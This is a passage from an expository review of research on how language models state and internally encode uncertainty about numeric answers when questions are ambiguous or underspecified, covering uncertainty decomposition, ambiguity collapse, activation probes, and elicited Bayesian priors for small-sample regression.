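The AFC question has two readings, whereas most SQuAD questions are clear but lack the passage that answers them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous when it is unclear what the user is asking, and underspecified when that is clear but facts needed for the answer are missing. By these definitions, the benchmark question about Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" is ambiguous, while the rainfall question is underspecified.

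Missing context and ambiguity have the same effect on the correct width of a prior, because possible countries and possible meanings are both contexts in the law of total variance. Ambiguity may be easier to notice, however. Huang and colleagues argue that the wording of an ambiguous question tends to show its competing readings, whereas a clear question contains no sign of the fact it lacks.

### Separating out the part due to the question

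Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure how much of a model's uncertainty a clarification would remove. They generate several possible clarifications of a question and have several models answer each one. Let q(z,θ) be the distribution of answers from model θ to clarification z, q(θ) its average over the clarifications, and q the average over the models as well. Then

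H(q) = E[H(q(z,θ))] + E[KL(q(z,θ) ‖ q(θ))] + E[KL(q(θ) ‖ q)]

H is entropy, E is an average over clarifications and models, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term, the residual part, is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. The second, the specification part, measures how much the answers depend on the clarification. The third measures disagreement between the models, which Vashurin and colleagues treat as epistemic uncertainty.

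The equation holds because each divergence is measured from an average. For a single model, the average of KL(q(z) ‖ q) equals H(q) minus the average of H(q(z)). The specification part is therefore the expected fall in entropy when someone clarifies the question, and it corresponds to the between-context variance.

Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications and two possible answers. If the first clarification makes one answer 90% likely and the second makes the other 90% likely, the total entropy is 0.69, of which 0.37 is specification and 0.33 is residual. If the answers are evenly split under both clarifications, the total is still 0.69, but the specification part is zero. The original question has the same answer distribution in both cases, but clarifying it would help only in the first. Vashurin and colleagues point out that the split can never be determined from questions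 and answers alone. Determining it requires some model of what the user might have meant.

Their main test has two parts. For the first, they took 1,000 passages with questions and removed the key text from a copy of each. The second uses 1,141 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries that annotators had checked for multiple readings. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for every input, and three groups of small open models gave the answers. The table shows how well each score distinguished incomplete inputs from complete ones. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every incomplete input scored higher than every complete one.

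| Score | Key text removed | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| Specification part | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Residual part | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Total uncertainty without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 |

Ordinary uncertainty rose when the passage lacked its key text, and the decomposition improved detection only a little. For ambiguous questions, ordinary uncertainty detected the ambiguity no better than chance. The likely reason for the difference is that a model without the key text has to guess, and its guesses vary, while a model given an ambiguous question may know the answer to one reading and give it every time.

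The two columns are not fully comparable. Each damaged passage has an intact version, while the ambiguous and unambiguous queries are different questions that may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model than the ones answering, wrote the clarifications, so it accounts for some of the success in detecting ambiguity. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that the specification part will be too small if the generator produces too few meanings and too large if it produces implausible ones.

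Results with images were similar. As a grey mask hid more of the pictured object, only the specification part's share of the total uncertainty grew steadily. The residual part was usually the best of the three components at identifying wrong answers to complete text questions, though ordinary total uncertainty did slightly better.

In an earlier experiment from *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), one model read another model's differing answers to a question and judged whether the question was unclear or the answering model lacked knowledge. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty in the cases judged unclear and had little effect in those attributed to missing knowledge.

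### Ambiguity collapse

Researchers call it ambiguity collapse when a model gives one confident answer to a question with several meanings. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define it formally. Let Z be the intended meaning of a question x and Y the answer. The ambiguity of the question is the entropy of its meanings, A(x) = H(Z | x). A model with answer entropy H_θ(Y | x) shows ambiguity collapse if

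A(x) > α and H_θ(Y | x) < β, for thresholds α > β ≥ 0

Let U be the entropy the answer should have, and let η be the absolute difference between U and A(x). Then U is at least A(x) − η, which is greater than α − η. Since the model's entropy is below β, it is lower than U by more than α − β − η.

A question with two equally likely meanings has an A(x) of 0.69. A model that gives one answer with 95% probability and another with 5% has an entropy of 0.20. If each meaning has its own definite answer, the correct entropy is also 0.69, so the model's is too low by 0.49. If both meanings lead to the same answer, the correct entropy is zero and confidence is justified. The definition would still count this case as collapse, but η would be 0.69, so the bound would no longer imply that the model's entropy is too low.

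*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) distinguishes two cases in which a model gives the same answer for every meaning of an ambiguous question. In "suppression", the model recognises the different meanings, and its answers should differ. In "latent ambiguity", the correct answers are the same. The spread of answers can exaggerate ambiguity when a question has one meaning but the model can express the answer in several ways.

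Another limitation of the definition is that entropy ignores the distance between numeric values. Two equally likely countries always give an ambiguity of 0.69, whether their correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.7 and −0.1, although the between-context variance is 64 times as large in the second case. A definition for numeric priors would instead have to test whether the stated variance is well below the total variance.

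*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) provides direct evidence of collapse. It found lower uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions than for questions that models answered wrongly, because the models committed to one arbitrary reading of an ambiguous question and answered it with apparent confidence. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a conceptual paper, attributes collapse to training that rewards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging. It adds that no prompt can specify everything, so models fill in the remaining details from patterns in their training data.

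Some models may be confident because they have learned only one of the possible answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question that could refer to either of two *Jungle Book* films. A model that has learned about both can recognise two valid answers, while one that has learned only about the 2016 film has a single answer, Scarlett Johansson, and no basis for uncertainty. Larger, more capable models tended to recognise more of the valid answers. Greater knowledge can therefore increase the spread of a model's answers, as it should when the question doesn't specify the film.

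### Using ambiguity to predict errors

If ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores, knowing which questions are ambiguous should make the scores more useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested this with six uncertainty scores and five open models. High uncertainty was a good sign of a wrong answer when the question was unambiguous, but error rates on ambiguous questions were similar whether uncertainty was low or high.

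They then trained error predictors that took ambiguity into account. One version used separate predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, based on either the annotated labels or a classifier's estimate of ambiguity. The results below are for Qwen3-14B. A score of 0 means rejecting the answers with the highest predicted risk works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it removes every wrong answer before any correct one.

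| Dataset and uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Annotated labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

(Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning.)

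Ambiguity information helped, but much less when the predictor already had all six scores. Oddly, a rather inaccurate classifier often helped more than the annotations did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier may have picked up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity, because it also used features of the model's answers. The modest gains from the annotated labels are therefore better evidence of how much ambiguity information helps. All the figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results.

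One example asks how many levels Pac-Man has. The dataset accepts both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor using semantic entropy alone put the chance of an error at 73.8% because the model's answers varied. A predictor that also used estimated ambiguity put it at almost zero.

That correction would be wrong for the rainfall table. When a question has several accepted answers, as the Pac-Man question does, disagreement between them does not indicate an error, so an error predictor should discount the spread due to ambiguity. The rainfall table comes from only one country, and a prior centred on the wrong one will miss the data, so a numeric prior has to be wide enough to include that spread.

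### Whether models notice that information is missing

Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems in which a known number of facts, k, is missing. In a simple example, the model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. In the worst case it needs three more facts: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The other problems come from logic, mathematics, gene regulation and medical guidelines.

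In the logic problems, the researchers asked models how many facts were missing. The models almost always recognised that something was missing, answering "none" for only 0.6% of the problems. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time, and when exactly two were missing, they underestimated about four times as often as they overestimated. No model identified the full set of missing facts for more than 40% of the problems with two facts missing or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

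When the models could ask for facts one at a time, they often stopped asking too early. They solved the logic problems once they had all the facts, so reasoning ability was not the obstacle there. Mentioning the specific missing facts in their reasoning predicted success, but a general remark that more information was needed did not.

These results suggest that the uncertainty ranges models state may be too narrow, although the study did not measure any. Choosing a standard deviation requires identifying which facts are missing and estimating how far each could move the answer. A model that identifies only one of two missing facts, such as the country but not the year, will probably leave out part of the variance. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer current.

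The setting also made it easy to notice that facts were missing, because the researchers asked how many were, which an ordinary user does not do. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave no such hint in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, which tested three deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Conversations between real researchers and one of the agents had shown what people leave out of their first attempts: the scope of the question (such as time, place or population), technical terms, and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks.

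Removing the scope is most like leaving the country out of the rainfall question. The agents asked the user for the missing scope in at most 1.7% of cases, depending on the agent and benchmark. In 57% to 97% of cases, they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. In the rest, they stated an assumption and continued. Even with all three kinds of information removed, only GPT-5.4 asked questions with any frequency, in 13% to 18% of cases. At least one of the other agents did not support multi-turn conversation, so its failure to ask is less surprising.

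Agents given vaguer questions wrote reports that met the user's original needs much less well. On ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, removing all three kinds of information cut the agents' scores by 60% to 65%. Some loss was inevitable, because the researchers graded each report against the complete question, which the agent had not seen. The reports often answered a different question, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly.

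One question was about nebulised (inhaled) tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the report was mostly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease made no difference, because the answer was the same either way.

Wen and colleagues also traced where the words in the agents' search queries came from. When the user's question was vaguer, more of the words came from neither the question nor the documents already found, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps from their training. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent did not notice that anything was missing, perhaps because agents notice only the more serious gaps.

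### From text answers to standard deviations

None of these experiments asked a model for the standard deviation of an unknown number. Most measured the spread of repeated answers. A model could vary its answers sensibly but always state a standard deviation of 0.1, or the reverse. The closest numeric test, the random-name probe, removed all the context at once rather than a single fact.

The reasoning behind the experiments also applies to numeric estimates. Rubin's rule was designed for them, and uncertainty should grow as information is removed, whether it is expressed as a stated width or a set of samples. The size of the effects may differ, because an exact text answer is usually either available or lost, while a model that isn't told the country can still make a reasonable guess at a correlation.

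A direct test would be to ask a model each question with and without naming the country, using countries whose true correlations are known. The questions would need to include some pairs of variables whose correlation varies by country and some whose correlation doesn't. A model that always states an uncertainty of 0.1 would fail on the first kind, and one that widens its prior by the same large amount for every vague question would fail on the second.

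## Comparisons of what models state with what they encode

A model might state a standard deviation of 0.1 for the rainfall correlation even though the question leaves out the country. The network may have computed a suitably wide distribution that the stated number doesn't reflect, or it may contain no better estimate.

If the network encodes the wider uncertainty but fails to report it, its token probabilities or activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) should show a width closer to 0.37, the correct value for three equally likely countries. These readings should be wide even if researchers don't use known answers to obtain them, and should narrow when someone names the country. If the network lacks the knowledge, every reading should be about as narrow as the stated width, or wide for reasons unrelated to the country, and only outside data could correct it.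 A network could also fall between these cases, encoding that the country is missing but not how much correlations differ between countries.

### Token probabilities and stated intervals

Epstein and colleagues compared the intervals GPT-4o-mini stated on numeric questions with its token probabilities. They asked the model for the answer's power of ten as a single whole number and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They rescaled these to add up to 1, then collected integers, starting with the most probable, until the total passed the requested confidence level. This method uses no known answers.

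| Requested level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated (lower is better) | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The higher coverage is what we would expect if models fail to report uncertainty they encode, but the intervals also seem to be much wider. If widths and misses were about the same at the 90% and 99% levels, the scores imply an average width of about 16 powers of ten for the token probabilities and 5 for the stated intervals. The score measures width from the smallest to the largest integer collected, so a stray integer with little probability can widen an interval enormously. At the 90% level, the penalty for the extra width outweighs the benefit of higher coverage. The token probabilities therefore encode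 more uncertainty than the stated intervals express, though not necessarily on the questions that warrant it. In the correlation experiment, token probabilities raised coverage only from 49% to 60% before tuning.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that, for multiple-choice questions, token probabilities gave the best-calibrated confidence and stated numbers the worst, with agreement between repeated answers and confidence expressed in words in between. This too suggests a reporting failure, but the confidence in a multiple-choice answer is the probability of a single token, and a standard deviation can't be read from a single token's probability.

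### Numeric distributions from activations

Piskorz and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations already contain a whole distribution for the next number before the model writes a digit. They gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model, series of numbers as text and recorded the last token's activations in the final eight layers. They then trained a probe, a small model that takes these activations as input, to predict seven quantiles of Llama's distribution for the next number. The training data were about 66,000 synthetic series, including sine waves and random noise, with ranges from ±1 to ±10,000.

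Because the numbers differ so much in size, one part of the probe predicts the power of ten and another predicts the value divided by that power. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a number y drawn from the model, the value part minimises a scaled version of the pinball loss:

loss = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

Raising q by a small amount lowers the loss by τ times that amount for each draw above q and raises it by (1 − τ) times that amount for each draw below q. These effects balance when a share τ of the draws lies below q, which makes q the τ-quantile. The method therefore doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution.

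On synthetic series, the probe's 95% intervals contained between 95.4% and 96.1% of Llama's draws. The probe did less well on real series, of which Piskorz and colleagues assembled about 45,000 from 31 datasets. Its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the draws when it was trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% on datasets left out of its training, and 67.7% when it was trained only on synthetic series.

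All these percentages measure coverage of the model's own draws, which also served as the training targets. A perfect probe of an overconfident model would therefore reproduce the overconfidence. If Llama almost always wrote 0.6 for the rainfall correlation, the probe would learn a narrow interval around 0.6, and 95% coverage of the draws would not show whether the interval contained the true correlation. When Piskorz and colleagues tested against the true next values, they compared point predictions. The probe and the average of Llama's draws both had a mean squared error of 0.056, compared with 0.072 for a Gaussian process, a standard statistical forecaster.

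The experiment is good evidence that activations largely determine the spread of the answers in advance. It can't separate the two explanations, because nobody asked Llama to state a width and the spread of the draws may not represent a belief. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), prompts told models to sample people's heights from a specified distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the samples had standard deviations of about 1 to 6 cm. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch, and cites earlier work in which a model's description of public opinion was more accurate than its pooled individual answers. In such cases the sampling is at fault, and a probe that predicted the samples perfectly would give a narrower distribution than the model could have described.

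### Probes trained on true answers

Other researchers have trained probes to predict the true values instead. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They trained a linear model to predict official statistics from the activations, and tested it on counties in states excluded from its training data. It usually ranked the counties more accurately than the language models' written answers did, with the largest gains on obscure statistics such as the share of mortgages seriously in arrears. For well-known figures such as population, the written answers were as good or better. Except for population, the written answers also clustered on a few values, much as GPT-4o's standard deviations clustered on 0.1.

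The network probably contains better estimates than it writes, because Buckmann and colleagues also improved the estimates without any true values for the target statistic, by training on other statistics and on the model's own written answers. When the linear model was trained on true values, the official statistics could have supplied knowledge that the network lacked. For example, the linear model might learn from other states that signs of poverty in the activations go with mortgage arrears, even if the network did not encode that connection. The reporting failure here concerns the model's best guess, and the study did not examine the widths of its uncertainty estimates.

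Training probes on known answers is a bigger problem for claims about calibration, because known answers can be used to correct almost any confidence score. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model specialised in forecasting news events. The probes had a much lower calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers) than the model's stated confidence. Part of that advantage comes from the outcomes used to train the probes.

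In a more informative experiment, they removed a news article from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. The size of the change in behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's activations and only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. Activations can thus reflect a loss of context that is not mentioned in the model's text.

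In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models encode information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state a confidence. They studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on question answering. One linear probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations (cosine below 0.04). Steering the stated confidence to match the first probe's prediction improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

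The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, and probes with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions if the activations are correlated. When Miao and Ungar derived the directions by comparing group averages, the cosine was as high as +0.26 for models that only rated their confidence, and −0.63 for models that answered and rated in one reply. If the same happens with numeric estimates, asking for a best guess and a standard deviation together, as most prompts for priors do, could make the standard deviation worse.

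*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that such probes may succeed merely by detecting that a question is hard. When the baseline included question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This objection matters less for numeric priors, because a model needs to recognise a hard question to widen its interval.

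### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, approached the problem without looking inside the network. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher result. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about the probability and others about what to do. They then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, the assumed relationship is

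log odds of "yes" = aⱼ + bⱼ × log odds of z, with bⱼ > 0

A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and aⱼ and bⱼ set where and how sharply the model switches. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time.

They next inferred z from one stated probability alone and compared its predictions with those based on all the other answers:

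share recovered = (C₁ − 0.5) / (C − 0.5)

C₁ is the share of pairs put in the right order using one answer, and C is the share using all the others. Chance is 0.5 for both, so the two are compared with the ratio (C₁ − 0.5)/(C − 0.5). If C is 0.90 and C₁ is 0.87, the ratio is 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The best models exceeded 90%.

If the problem were purely one of reporting, with a model acting on a belief that its stated probability expressed badly, the model's other answers would have predicted its decisions much better than the stated probability did. That happened with the weaker models. Comparing the order of cases can't detect uniform exaggeration, such as stating 95% while acting on 80%. Smolin and Wilder partly tested for this by telling the models to act whenever the probability exceeded a threshold between 5% and 33%. Of the three models they illustrate, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra,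 switched closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the same choice as a bet.

The study measures consistency, so a model that was equally overconfident in all 16 answers would still count as consistent. It also can't detect information in the activations that affects none of the answers. A single probability fully describes a belief about a yes-or-no event, but a belief about a number also needs a width. One could extend the method to numbers by asking a model for the chance that the rainfall correlation is below 0.3. If the model had stated a Gaussian with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that chance should be about 0.1%. An answer of 10% would imply a much wider distribution than the one it stated.

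In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half the variance in the stated probabilities came from differences between the chains. Even if a stated probability accurately reflects the model's belief at that moment, it leaves out the variation between chains.

### Signs of ambiguity inside the network

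The experiments most similar to the unnamed-country example test whether a model's activations show that information is missing. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six open models to detect questions that the given information cannot answer. The probes also worked on other datasets with the same kind of gap. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics problems with missing information and 0.77 to 0.90 for incomplete passages. Language models routinely answer such questions anyway, so the signal often goes unused. In conversations, however, the probes were no better than a classifier that only counted words. Detecting that a fact is missing also doesn't show how much that fact could change the answer.

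Models also seem to encode whether wording is ambiguous. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) traced this signal to a small number of neurons and used them to steer models from confident answers towards abstention. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions in the models' activations instead. They took pairs of an ambiguous sentence and a rewrite that settles its meaning, subtracted the rewrite's activations from the ambiguous sentence's, and averaged the differences. They did this separately for four kinds of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings and sentences with two grammatical structures.

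Adding one of these directions to the activations made models more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, though stronger for sentences that were ambiguous. In one example, a model had correctly described a question about the birth of the "current Dalai Lama" as clear. With the direction added, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous, although "current" identifies the person. The direction may therefore partly control how likely a model is to mention ambiguity, whether or not any is present.

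Nikas and colleagues then used the directions in a fine-tuning method called DART. It trains a model on questions with known answers while discouraging changes to the activations in any other direction. The loss for each question is

loss = (1 − λ) × (−log p) + λ × ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and h and h₀ are the activations of the model being trained and the original model. P keeps only the part of a change along the ambiguity directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The weight λ equals p, so as the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, weight shifts from learning the answer to the penalty. At p = 0.9, the penalty gets nine tenths of the weight.

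On the ambiguous search queries of AmbigQA, the results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | Accuracy (F1, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Adding ambiguity directions, no training | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

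Ordinary fine-tuning alone achieves 92% of DART's reduction in calibration error. The fairest test of the ambiguity directions compares them with random directions, and it shows calibration error dropping from 0.136 to 0.090. DART also had the lowest calibration error on multiple-choice tests, so the ambiguity directions probably do help, but the effect is small.

These results do not support the idea that the model simply misreports its uncertainty. The confidence scores came from the probabilities of the model's answers, so the original model was overconfident before it stated any number. Nikas and colleagues call their conclusions about how models represent ambiguity preliminary. They did not compare their directions with ones for difficulty or general uncertainty, and they did not consider vague questions. The rainfall question doesn't name a country, which makes it underspecified rather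 than ambiguous, so a direction found from sentences with several meanings might not respond to the omission at all.

### Falling back on common words

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied what a model predicts when the context tells it little. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix to get a score for every token. Liu and colleagues found one direction in which the resulting scores approximately reproduce how common each token is in ordinary text. They split the final vector into λ times this direction and a perpendicular remainder. (This λ is unrelated to the weight in DART.) Since the model exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, the sum becomes a product:

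p(token) ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

If one token is 100 times as common as another, the first factor favours it by 100 to 1 when λ is 1, by 10 to 1 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0.

λ rose as a prompt's opening changed from "In the Louvre" to vaguer phrases such as "In this world". It fell as a passage supplied more context, jumped when the text switched to another article, and stayed high when the words were in random order. It therefore seems to track how much the context helps rather than how long it is.

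Evidence that λ affects the answers is weaker. Multiplying λ by 0.65 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on 1,536 mathematics problems from 87.7% to about 89.5%, while changes of the same size in a random direction only lowered accuracy. Each of nine models improved at its best setting, but only two improved significantly, and the best of several settings will often show some gain by chance.

A network that falls back on common tokens when context is missing may not state a larger standard deviation. When the reply has to be a number, the context rules out ordinary words, and the frequency factor favours common numbers. GPT-4o's habitual 0.1 would fit this pattern, but this is speculation. Liu and colleagues suggest that numerals might have their own fallback direction, but they did not test numeric estimates, and nobody outside OpenAI can compute λ for GPT-4o without its weights.

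### The curse of ambiguity

In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue that networks learn widely spread distributions less accurately than concentrated ones. They use "ambiguity" to mean the number k of tokens that could plausibly come next, whatever the reason.

The analysis covers the last layer of a network with h activations and a vocabulary of d tokens. Each stored context affects the scores of k tokens, so contexts interfere more as k grows, and the number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to hd/k. An ideal network needs h ≥ 2k to represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens exactly. Learning is also slower for larger k, because each of the k tokens appears only once in every k examples. Each training example contains just one continuation, and the resulting sampling noise leaves a permanent error of (k −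 1)/(4k) in the simplified model, which is zero for one continuation and 0.225 for ten.

Zucchet and colleagues measured the prediction errors of a small network trained on artificial text with known word probabilities. Among contexts that were equally frequent in training, those with more possible next words had larger errors. They found the same pattern in the open model OLMo-2 1B, although they had to use the larger OLMo-2 13B's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities.

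This supports the lack-of-knowledge explanation in a general way, because a vague question calls for a spread-out answer. But the small network's errors do not explain narrow priors, because it gave probability to words that never occurred in that context, which made its distributions too wide. The result is also hard to reconcile with van Buuren's suggestion that the softmax concentrates probability on the leading answer. Narrowness may come from later training, which the OLMo checkpoints had not yet gone through. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made confidence read from inside the model less well calibrated.

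### Which explanation fits

| Evidence | Explanation it favours | Numeric quantity? | Missing context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability intervals (Epstein and colleagues) | Reporting failure, in part | Yes | Not tested |
| Distributions from activations (Piskorz and colleagues) | Neither | Yes | Not tested |
| Economic estimates from activations (Buckmann and colleagues) | Reporting failure, for best guesses | Yes | Not tested |
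| Accuracy and confidence directions (Miao and Ungar) | Reporting failure, in small models | No | Not tested |
| One belief behind 16 answers (Smolin and Wilder) | Against a pure reporting failure, in the best models | No | Not tested |
| Probes for missing information (Kamiński and colleagues) | Reporting failure, for the existence of a gap | No | Yes |
| Ambiguity directions and DART (Nikas and colleagues) | Mixed | No | Ambiguous wording only |
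| Fallback on common words (Liu and colleagues) | Reporting failure, weakly | No | Yes |
| Curse of ambiguity (Zucchet and colleagues) | Lack of knowledge, but predicts excess width | No | Not tested |

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Researchers need a model's weights to study its activations, so most of the evidence for a reporting failure comes from small open models. Smolin and Wilder could include commercial models, and they found that stated probabilities reflected beliefs better as models became more capable. A reporting failure could therefore be common in small models but minor in the most capable ones.

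No study in the table examined a numeric quantity with missing context. The closest results suggest that networks often encode that information is missing, but none shows that a network encodes how much the answer varies across the possible contexts. A test using the rainfall table would measure whether the spread in the activations or token probabilities falls from about 0.37 to 0.1 when the prompt names the country.

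## Applied studies: elicited priors in small-sample regression

A prior with too small a standard deviation causes problems when someone combines it with data, usually in a regression with a few dozen observations.

Suppose a researcher predicts a station's yearly rainfall from its altitude, average temperature and distance from the coast. A linear regression multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds the results. If the researcher rescales every variable to a standard deviation of 1, an altitude coefficient of 0.3 means a station one standard deviation higher should get 0.3 standard deviations more rain than another with the same temperature and distance from the coast. With 20 stations, uncorrelated variables and a noise variance of 0.5, each coefficient has a standard error of √(0.5/20), or about 0.16. The data alone can hardly distinguish a coefficient of 0.3 from zero, so the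 prior strongly influences the estimate.

### What a narrow prior costs

For uncorrelated variables, Zou and Liu give the expected squared error of the posterior mean. If the noise variance is σ², the prior has a standard deviation of τ and its mean is off by d, then with n observations

mean squared error = (σ⁴d² + nσ²τ⁴) / (σ² + nτ²)²

The d² term comes from the prior's mistake and the other term from noise in the data. Without a prior, the error is σ²/n. Requiring the prior to do at least as well, and cancelling the terms common to both sides, gives

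n(d² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

A guess that misses by up to about 1.4 of its own stated standard deviations (√2) therefore lowers the expected error at every sample size. A guess that misses by more helps only until n reaches σ²/(d² − 2τ²). With a noise variance of 0.5 and a guess that is off by 0.3, the errors are:

| Observations | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 0.1 | Prior with standard deviation 0.3 |
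|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0122 | 0.0047 |

The same guess can more than halve the error or more than double it, depending on the prior's width and the amount of data. The effect on coverage is larger. With 20 observations and the narrow prior, the posterior mean is off by 0.21 on average, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.085, so the 95% interval contains the true coefficient 14% of the time. With the wider prior, coverage is 95%. As with any prior-data conflict under a Gaussian, the error cannot be detected from the posterior's width.

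### AutoElicit

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, first posted in November 2024, tried to make the prior less dependent on one wording of the question. They write a system message and a user message that describe the task, and a language model rephrases each of them ten times. Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives 100 task descriptions. For each description k, the model states a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for every coefficient. The prior for a coefficient θ is the mixture

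p(θ) = Σ πₖ × (Gaussian density at θ with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ)

The weights πₖ are random numbers that add up to 1, drawn so that every possible set of weights is equally likely. Bayes' rule then combines the mixture with the data.

Capstick and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1. On each of six tasks and at every sample size, the best of the three elicited priors did better than a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an artificial task, the error after five examples was about a tenth as large, but the prompt stated the equation that generated the data. The most convincing result comes from a task to detect urinary tract infections from sensors in the home. It used private records of 78 people with dementia, which no model could have memorised. The elicited priors gave more accurate predictions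 at every sample size, and a model with an elicited prior reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled days, 220 days earlier in the study than a model without one.

A language model can also make the predictions itself, from a task description and some examples. To find the prior that GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to use for this, Capstick and colleagues told it to predict as a linear model would and gave it 25 random sets of feature values, with no example outcomes. They fitted a linear model to the predictions to get the implied coefficients, and repeated this five times for each of the 100 descriptions. The implied coefficients were often close to zero and differed from the elicited priors. On the five clinical tasks, the two distributions differed by 0.15 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference).

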